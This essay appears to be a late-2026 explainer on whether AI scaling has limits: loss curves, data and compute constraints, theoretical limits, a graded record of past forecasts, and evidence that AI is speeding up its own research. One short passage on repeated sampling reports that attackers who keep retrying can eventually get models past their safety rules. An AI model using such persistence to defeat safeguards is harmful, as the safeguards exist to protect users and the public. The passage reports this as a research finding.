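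People show that none of these shortages limits learning in general. A person grows up on something like 100 million words, roughly 100,000 times less text than the K2 model was trained on. The brain runs on about 20 watts (Coveney and Succi, 2025, *The wall confronting large language models*). The comparison isn't quite fair, because evolution did some of the work in advance. Still, a system can reach human ability with far less text and electricity than today's methods use, and nothing in the estimates suggests that supplies would run out exactly at that level.

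### The Stanford panel and the loss curves

On 10 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, known as AI100. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it is running into limits on data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new, high-quality data is in short supply and that the panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

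At first sight, the falling losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of the report show that the panel was simply wrong.

But the panel was describing inputs, not the results that a loss curve measures. Loss can fall quickly while good text gets scarcer if developers learn to get more out of each token and chip, and the panel itself expected better algorithms. Its account also fits OpenAI's long plateau in pretraining, which lasted until late 2025. A panel that spends months on a report will describe the recent past better than the present, and its members acknowledged this when they wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

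The panel's conclusion is weaker if it means that pretraining can bring little further improvement, because the losses of 2026 are strong evidence against that. The complaint about cost is also partly a judgement about value, since compute is too expensive only if nobody will pay for it, and so far companies have paid. OpenAI could help settle the question about data by publishing how much new text each model was trained on. If the 2026 models were trained on little more than GPT-4.5 was, the shortage is real and OpenAI has found a way around it.

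### What it costs to cut the error

Coveney and Succi think the compute needed for scaling is a much harder limit. If error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, then cutting it by a factor $r$ takes $r^{1/\alpha}$ times the compute. In many scientific simulations that use random sampling, $\alpha$ is 1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the compute. For language models, they take the exponents from the 2020 paper by Kaplan's group. The same reduction takes 10¹⁰ times the compute with $\alpha = 0.1$, which they call generous, and 10²⁰ times with the exponent for compute, 0.05. They conclude that making models larger can't make them reliable enough for science.

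The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as error. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.937, and a tenth of that is 0.194, far below the floor of 1.69. No amount of compute would get there, and nobody needs it to, because most of that loss is irreducible. Dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, defines error more usefully as the loss with the irreducible part taken away. The cost of a tenfold cut then looks quite different:

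| What shrinks tenfold | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| The whole loss, by the 2020 exponent | 10²⁰ times as much |
| Loss above the floor, by Hoffmann's values | about 5 million times as much |
| Loss above the floor, by Besiroglu's refit | about 400,000 times as much |

The last two are still enormous. At fourfold growth a year they would take about 11 and 9 years, with no improvement in methods.

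Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor on the loss makes matters worse, because the closer a model gets to it, the smaller the percentage by which the total loss falls with each increase in size. That is true, but a model that had learned everything there was to learn would have an exponent of zero on this measure, and so would appear to be the worst case.

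They have a better point about why the exponents are small. In a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, $\alpha$ is about $4/d$, where $d$ is the number of independent ways the data vary. This puts $\alpha$ below 0.1 whenever $d$ is above 40, and Succi and colleagues put $d$ for language at around 100. Rough, irregular data would make the exponent smaller still. If the theory is right, improvement is slow because language is complex, and a better training program may not be able to speed it up.

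Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a similar argument about methods. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but they don't change the steepness of the scaling curve. A computer scientist wouldn't call that great progress on a hard problem. In practice, though, a threefold saving each year, combined with chip capacity that grows 2.5 times a year, increases effective compute a hundredfold in a little over two years. Nobody knows how long the savings can continue.

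Coveney and Succi's case is weakest where it infers usefulness from loss. OpenAI's loss fell only 17%, from 0.913 with GPT-4 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the models went from struggling with school competitions to settling famous open problems. Even at Coveney and Succi's exponent of 0.05, that drop would take about 40 times the compute, which companies can afford. They themselves call loss a "pseudo-metric", since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often doesn't matter, and they leave reasoning models out of their analysis. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models beat humans at guessing the next token, so human performance is also a poor guide to how low the loss must go.

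### A plateau in two old model families

Marín (2025) measured a ceiling directly in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*. He tested two families of open models, Meta's OPT (seven models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (five models with 70 million to 6.9 billion). On 250 MMLU questions covering high-school maths, college maths and abstract algebra, the models scored 19% to 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their loss on the same questions fell by 31% as model size increased. Accuracy on arithmetic, by contrast, rose from 2.4% to 31%.

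Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 to 2 billion parameters brings little benefit on knowledge-intensive tasks. But "knowledge-intensive" is an odd description of maths problems, which test reasoning at least as much as knowledge. Du's group also saw scores on exam questions stay flat near chance until a model's loss fell below their threshold. LLaMA-13B, which has the same general design and is less than half the size of the largest OPT model, scored well above chance on MMLU as a whole. The flat scores are therefore probably specific to these models and how their developers trained them.

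The paper's MMLU scores are also inconsistent. In a second experiment, Marín swapped parts of one OPT model's internal calculations into another. Before the swap, the two models scored 50% and 43.8%, more than double the 19% to 20% in his main result. Scores such as 43.8% and 18.8% are what 7 and 3 right answers out of 16 would give, so this test may have used only 16 questions. Marín acknowledges that he ran the experiments in January 2024 and doesn't know whether the results apply to other models. He says they document "scaling limitations in specific implementations, not paradigm failures", which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

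### What no program can do

Some limits are certain because they follow from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, you could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite, running forever if it was predicted to stop and stopping if it was predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program can't exist. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable.

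A similar argument applies to language models. If we number every possible model and every possible question, we can define the correct answer to question 1 as an answer model 1 doesn't give, the correct answer to question 2 as one model 2 doesn't give, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, cites Mohsin and colleagues, who used this method to prove that language models must sometimes give false answers, and Xu and colleagues, who reached a similar result from learning theory.

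As Majumdar points out, such proofs show that failures must exist but not how many to expect on any given task. The unavoidable mistake could be on a question that nobody will ever ask. Turing's theorem implies that no program can settle every mathematical statement, but programs can still settle individual ones. For example, Kelly and colleagues list a computer-checkable proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis produced by AI. Tools and extra attempts can't remove the limit, since a model with tools is still a program. People presumably face it too, as there is no good evidence that the brain can do something that no computer can.

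Every network also has a finite capacity. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest K2 model can hold about 760 gigabytes. Its training text would take up about 2,700 gigabytes, even if compressed as well as the model's own loss allows. The model therefore can't have memorised all of it and must have kept general patterns and dropped details. This limit is easy to get around, because a model can look things up in a database, as people do in a library. It's also unclear whether the limit is lower than the brain's. Coveney and Succi estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, roughly a thousand for every parameter in a trillion-parameter model, but nobody knows how much usable knowledge either one stores per connection.

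### When the request doesn't settle the answer

Majumdar's own theorem says something about everyday work. Some requests don't contain enough information to determine the right answer, and no model can make up for what is missing. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

$$R^* = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the output the user wants, and $X$ is the information available to the model. $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ before the request arrives, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

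Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book "the morning train". Eight trains run that day, all equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Four leave in the morning, so the request removes one bit and leaves two. The ceiling, the share of the uncertainty that the request removes, is one third, and the best possible assistant will pick the right train a quarter of the time. The proof rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result that calculation can lose information about the traveller's wishes but can't create any, so a larger model has the same ceiling.

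If the assistant asks and learns that only one train will get the traveller to a meeting on time, the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar calls this part of the gap resolvable, and says that search tools, examples and follow-up questions all work by closing it. The rest is subjective, and the model cannot close it by looking things up because there is no fixed right answer. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap, medical diagnosis has a resolvable one, and creative writing has a subjective one.

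This ceiling is the same for people and machines that have the same information. A human colleague often does better on a vague request because they know more of the context, such as what was said in last month's meeting. A subjective gap means that no model can reliably produce the particular poem a reader had in mind. It doesn't limit how good the poem can be, and the reader may well prefer a different one.

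As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmark scores. On most writing tests, the five best models' scores are bunched together well below full marks, while the maths tests with bunched scores are nearly all close to 100%. This fits the theory, but bunching shows only that the models perform similarly, and the same improvement could still raise all their scores.

Majumdar also derives a scaling law in which only the scarcer input, model size or data, counts, whereas Hoffmann's formula adds a term for each. If Majumdar is right, a developer who runs out of text would gain almost nothing from a bigger model until more text became available. His derivation assumes that patterns in the training tasks follow a power law, which nobody has checked for a frontier model.

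### Checking and trying again

Long outputs are also harder to get right because a model builds each token on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An earlier version of Majumdar (2026), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the chance of failure over $L$ tokens at no less than $1 - e^{-\epsilon L}$. Majumdar defines $\epsilon$ as the highest error rate per token, but that can't be right, because a model that never erred would also fit this definition. The formula needs $\epsilon$ to be the lowest error rate. The later version uses different results, which show that accumulated error stays limited for outputs such as code, where each part depends mainly on its neighbours, but not for free-form writing.

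Checking a model's work as it goes can greatly improve its chance of finishing a long task. A model that makes a fatal error once in 1,000 tokens, on average, will succeed at a 5,000-token task less than 1% of the time. Suppose a reliable checker tests each block of 500 tokens and the model redoes any bad one. About 61% of blocks come out clean, so the model needs 1.65 attempts per block on average and finishes the task with 65% more computation. Coveney and Succi similarly suggest letting the language model propose steps, even wild ones, and having other parts of the system evaluate them. That largely gets around the limit they describe, wherever a good evaluator exists. A program can test a block of code, but it's much harder to tell halfway through a novel whether chapter two was a mistake.

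Repeating the whole task also helps, with diminishing returns. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines a finding by Brown and colleagues, who gave models many independent attempts at maths and coding problems. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. On any one problem, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. The average failure rate falls more slowly because the easy problems are solved early, leaving the hard ones. If a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and a 0.01% chance on the rest, it will solve about half of all the problems with 100 attempts at each, and about 82% with 10,000.

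Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules. A safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt can therefore still fail against someone who keeps trying.

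## How past forecasts have fared, and what AI-run research changes

Estimates of data, chips and power don't give a date when AI will stop improving. For years some people have predicted such a date anyway, while others have predicted rapid progress. By late 2026 there was enough of a record to check both kinds of forecast.

### Predictions of a plateau

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, and that predicting text better was not the same as understanding it. He thought that returns from scale might already be diminishing, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with older methods that follow explicit rules.

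His timing was poor. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the step up from GPT-3.5 lowered OpenAI's loss by more than the next three years did. But OpenAI's pretraining progress was flat over those three years, so something like his wall did appear, one model later than he expected. His complaint that the models are unreliable still holds. His remedy has arguably held up better than his forecast, since current agents run programs and submit proofs to checkers, which are rule-following tools of roughly the kind he wanted.

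By mid-2024, some computer scientists were making a more careful argument. They pointed out that scaling laws predict lower loss, but nothing guarantees that new abilities will keep coming with it. If models can do only the sorts of task that appear in their training data, adding more will stop helping once the data covers all those tasks. They also thought that good text was running short and that customers wanted cheaper models more than bigger ones. They said scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over, but that it would almost certainly not lead on its own to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.

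Experiments on downstream tasks confirmed the point about abilities. The pressure for cheaper models was also real. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for programmers within five months. The idea that models can't go much beyond their training data has held up less well, because AI has now proved theorems that no person had proved. Each step in those proofs may have resembled steps in the data, but a limit that allows such proofs doesn't restrict models much. Nobody has tested the claim about scaling alone, because developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning instead.

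In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. These reports were right about pretraining. Orion became GPT-4.5, and the losses that OpenAI published two years later confirm that it gained little on GPT-4. But many readers wrongly concluded that AI as a whole was slowing down. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, so the next method was already in use when the reports appeared.

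People in this debate often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI could improve enormously and still fall short of AGI, so this isn't really a forecast of a plateau. The question also had no deadline, and people can disagree about whether the models of 2026 are scaled-up versions of early 2025 approaches or something new. The respondents may yet be right, but anyone who took the survey to mean that little would happen in the next two years was badly misled.

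When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators again decided that progress was levelling off. OpenAI had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate, but users quickly found silly mistakes. Marcus restated his case in The New York Times that September. Yet GPT-5 scored three points higher on Epoch AI's index than o3, which was less than four months older. The index was rising by 14 points a year, so a model on trend would have gained about four. People who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had reason to be disappointed, but OpenAI had already released much of that improvement in o1 and o3. The critics were right about pretraining again, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had not yet begun to fall quickly.

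### Predictions of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

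| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
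| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The result in maths surprised nearly everyone, including Todd, who had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in July 2025.

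Forecasters were better at predicting the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Other forecasters have overestimated progress by more. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

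AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of famous predictions, gives a very different impression from Todd's. Of the five predictions it had settled by August, only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, which are the most likely to be extreme, while Todd mostly scored ordinary estimates from large panels. Both records can be accurate, and together they suggest that typical forecasts have underestimated progress while bold ones with near deadlines have often overestimated it.

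### Why the next forecast may not be too low

The six misses in Todd's table are weaker evidence for raising the next forecast than six independent misses would be, because many of them share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend lasted, so many of his forecasts were too low.

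Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his main ones by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Correcting again for errors that forecasters have already fixed would make the forecasts too high.

Forecasts that extend a trend can be too low right up until the trend ends. Suppose some measure of AI goes 10, 20, 50, 150 and then 160, and a forecaster always assumes that the latest growth rate will continue. After the first two values, she predicts 40, but the next value is 50. She then predicts 125, and the value is 150. Her next prediction is 450, and the value is 160. Something like this happened with computer processors. Their clock speeds rose for decades with no sign of stopping, then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the heat and the cost.

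The record is stronger evidence against confident predictions of a nearby ceiling than for any particular date. Forecasts for the next few years also depend heavily on how much AI will speed up AI research, which can't be determined from earlier trends.

### How the loop works

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. People have speculated about it since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. The loop has three links:

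1. **Capability to labour.** A better model can write more of the code, run more of the experiments and suggest more of the ideas, so a company has more research labour.
2. **Labour to research effort.** The extra labour speeds up research, provided there are enough chips to test the ideas.
3. **Research effort to capability.** The research finds better training methods, and these produce a better model.

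Then the loop starts again. Whether it fades or accelerates depends on whether each round's gain is smaller or larger than the last. Suppose a new model is 10 points better on a capability index, and follow what that one improvement leads to under three assumptions:

| Round | Each gain is 0.7 times the last | Gains stay equal | Each gain is 1.3 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
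| 2 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 10 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 10 | 28.6 |
| **Total after 5 rounds** | **27.7** | **50** | **90.4** |
| **Total after 20 rounds** | **33.3** | **200** | **about 6,300** |

With a ratio of 0.7, the total never exceeds 33.4 points, however many rounds there are. With a ratio of 1.3, the total soon becomes absurdly large, so something outside the example would have to stop its growth.

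Even a fading loop speeds up progress. If people and new chips add 10 points every round, and each contribution leads to a series of shrinking further gains, overall progress settles at about 33 points a round instead of 10. Even if each gain were only half the size of the one before, the pace would eventually double. A company that starts improving its models twice as fast may therefore have a loop that is useful but can't sustain itself.

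Economists write the same idea as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

where $A$ is a measure of AI's ability or efficiency, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ shows how strongly present ability affects the speed of improvement. If $r$ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as AI improves. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and in the equation $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date.

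Nobody thinks a real system would reach infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even approaching it is harder than the equation suggests, because each round of improvement takes time. Suppose each round adds 10 points, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 24 months. But if no round can take less than three months, the acceleration ends with the third, and progress settles at 10 points every three months, four times the original pace. Large training runs now take three or four months, so developers would need a much quicker way to improve a model to keep accelerating beyond that point.

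Self-improvement also doesn't remove a capability ceiling. AI systems doing research might get past a method ceiling by finding a better method, as human researchers have. But if machine learning as a whole has a ceiling not far above present systems, self-improvement would only bring AI there sooner.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop's strength comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, they estimated that the company's recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as its earlier progress, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'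 models gave 1.4.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess because some of the evidence is redacted, and METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

If the guess is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from both better methods and chips, so to double the total, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner,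 which raises the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate research, reassesses each link in the loop. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in research labour. He changed his mind less about the link from labour to research effort. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of chips for experiments, which rules out the strictest theories of a chip bottleneck, but a shortage could still slow research later. He also thinks the link from research effort to capability is a little stronger than he had assumed, since some recent progress seems to have come easily, such as the gains from reinforcement learning.

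Davidson therefore expects companies to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he is much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. He says it "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks the world isn't ready for that.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7 times. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts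 at virtually every task before 2028.

They used several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in models' research taste, or skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, using only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

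Most of these dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. The February date is the least reliable. Even in the version of the model with the fastest predicted progress, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance, so the new forecast comes from a small and unusual set of simulated histories. When the group also required those histories to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The researchers looked for flaws in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

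The group has revised its forecasts often, in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but these changes suggest a wide margin of error around 2027.

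### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion six weeks before METR's study. He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

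The economic model that Naam cites comes from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists and AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the same institute, multiply the strengths of the links together and ask whether the product is above 1. By their estimates, the loop can sustain itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that period Anthropic's engineers went from little or no benefit to a self-reported fourfold one. Spreading a factor of four over 16 points gives

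$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9% a point. That is a little under 0.6 of the threshold, and the true benefit was probably less than fourfold. But it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the benefit per point has been rising.

The rule for fading loops allows a rough comparison of these estimates with METR's. A loop with 0.56 of the strength it needs should eventually speed up progress by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times. Naam's estimate implies only 0.1 to 0.2 of the necessary strength, and a speed-up of 11% to 25%. The AI Futures Project's speed-up of 1.7 times requires a strength of at least 0.41. If METR's evidence holds up, it is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate. It could fit a strong loop that doesn't sustain itself, like Cunningham's, or an accelerating loop at an early stage.

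A shortage of chips could still weaken the loop as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes five days, so extra labour can at most double its speed. Real researchers have more flexibility, since they can design smaller or more informative experiments when chips are scarce, but it is unclear how much this helps. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at four AI companies' use of labour and chips from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could largely replace chips, and the other implied that it hardly could.

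Some improvements may help only when training runs get bigger, so AI-run research might discover excellent methods that are of little use until more chips arrive years later. Other improvements soon reach a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, an AI can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process that are easy to measure and the remaining parts then slow progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden take-off, though he expected at least a year of rapid progress.

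Companies could also overcome a shortage of chips more slowly, by spending the extra earnings from better AI on hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its model. In one simulation, AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. That would still be extraordinary, though much later than the AI Futures Project's 2027.

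### Measurements that would settle it

The two sides expect different results from several measurements that companies could make now:

| Measurement | If the loop will fade | If it will accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity for each index point | Stays below about 15% | Rises above 15% and stays there |
| Pace of progress while the number of chips grows as usual | Levels off, even as AI does more of the research | Keeps rising |
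| Extra research from more AI labour on the same chips | Shrinks quickly | Stays large |
| Benefits of new methods | Appear mainly in bigger training runs | Appear at present sizes too |

The productivity gain per index point matters most, and it may already have changed. If the staff estimates of a fourfold and then a twelvefold speed-up are comparable, the benefit tripled within months. By Cunningham's method, a tripling would put the loop over the threshold if it took fewer than about seven index points, or fewer than about four if labour is only half of what research needs, as Cotra assumes. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so a company would learn more by giving some teams the newest model and others an older one, then comparing their results.

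To test whether chips are the bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the chips and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, chips are the constraint. The economists also want companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of their technical advances that comes from AI.

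Anthropic already has some of this information. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

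## Why companies build larger systems without knowing the limit

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains why companies would keep building larger models without knowing what those models would be able to do. Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well, and lower loss tends to improve results on many tasks at once. Scaling laws therefore "de-risk" a large training run. The company knows roughly what it will pay and how much better the model will be overall, which is more than it could know about most research projects. But it doesn't know which abilities or harms will come with the improvement. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

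In the GPT-3 family, for example, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

The group also asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Nobody had built a language model for this task, and the group thought nobody should use one for it. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a program designed for the purpose. The model was also biased in the same way as COMPAS. When the prompt mentioned race, it was about 2.2 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. Both the ability and the bias grew as the models got larger, and nobody would have known about either without testing the models on this task.

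Most of the argument still holds. Ganguli and colleagues cited an estimate that GPT-3 cost several million dollars to train. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) puts OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, based on leaked financial documents. That figure may cover more than one model, but companies have clearly kept paying, and they still can't list a new model's abilities before training it.

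Predictions of loss have held up better than the assumption that lower loss brings in more money. The 2022 paper argues that a company can calculate the return on a training run if it finds something valuable that improves smoothly as loss falls. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and was still less capable overall, as well as expensive to run. A model's earnings also depend on what competitors are selling at the time, which scaling laws don't predict. A training run can therefore be a risky investment even though predictable loss makes it a fairly safe engineering project.

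### What the best model earns

Anthropic's accounts show how much a leading model can bring in. The company had to publish them in a prospectus, called an S-1, before it could sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
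| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating margin without stock-based pay and some charitable charges | 19% | 15% |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had been only $1.4 billion. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the latest quarter, mostly because of an accounting rule. Some investors hold notes that convert into shares, and these notes become more valuable when the company does. The increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

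Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its competitors'. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If he is right, falling slightly behind for a few months greatly slows a company's growth, which is a good reason to hurry with the next model. But he also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer, and one quarter's figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

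Customers care about price too. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, roughly a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which mainly covers 2025, found the best models so close that capability was "no longer a clear differentiator". When the gap is narrow, a company can take the lead more easily with one good model but has more trouble keeping it.

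### Costs that more users share

A training run costs the same no matter how many people use the model. If the run costs $10 billion and the model has 10 million users, each user has to cover $1,000. With a billion users, the share is $10. A company with few customers therefore has to charge more or accept losses, while a company with a huge market can afford a larger run, which may attract still more customers.

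Building larger systems favours companies that were already big. In *What if tech execs don’t really need all these data centers*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that there are many ways to build AI, some of which use much less power. She thinks it is no accident that the industry settled on the large-scale approach while cloud-computing companies dominated AI research, because those companies can bear the initial cost better than smaller competitors.

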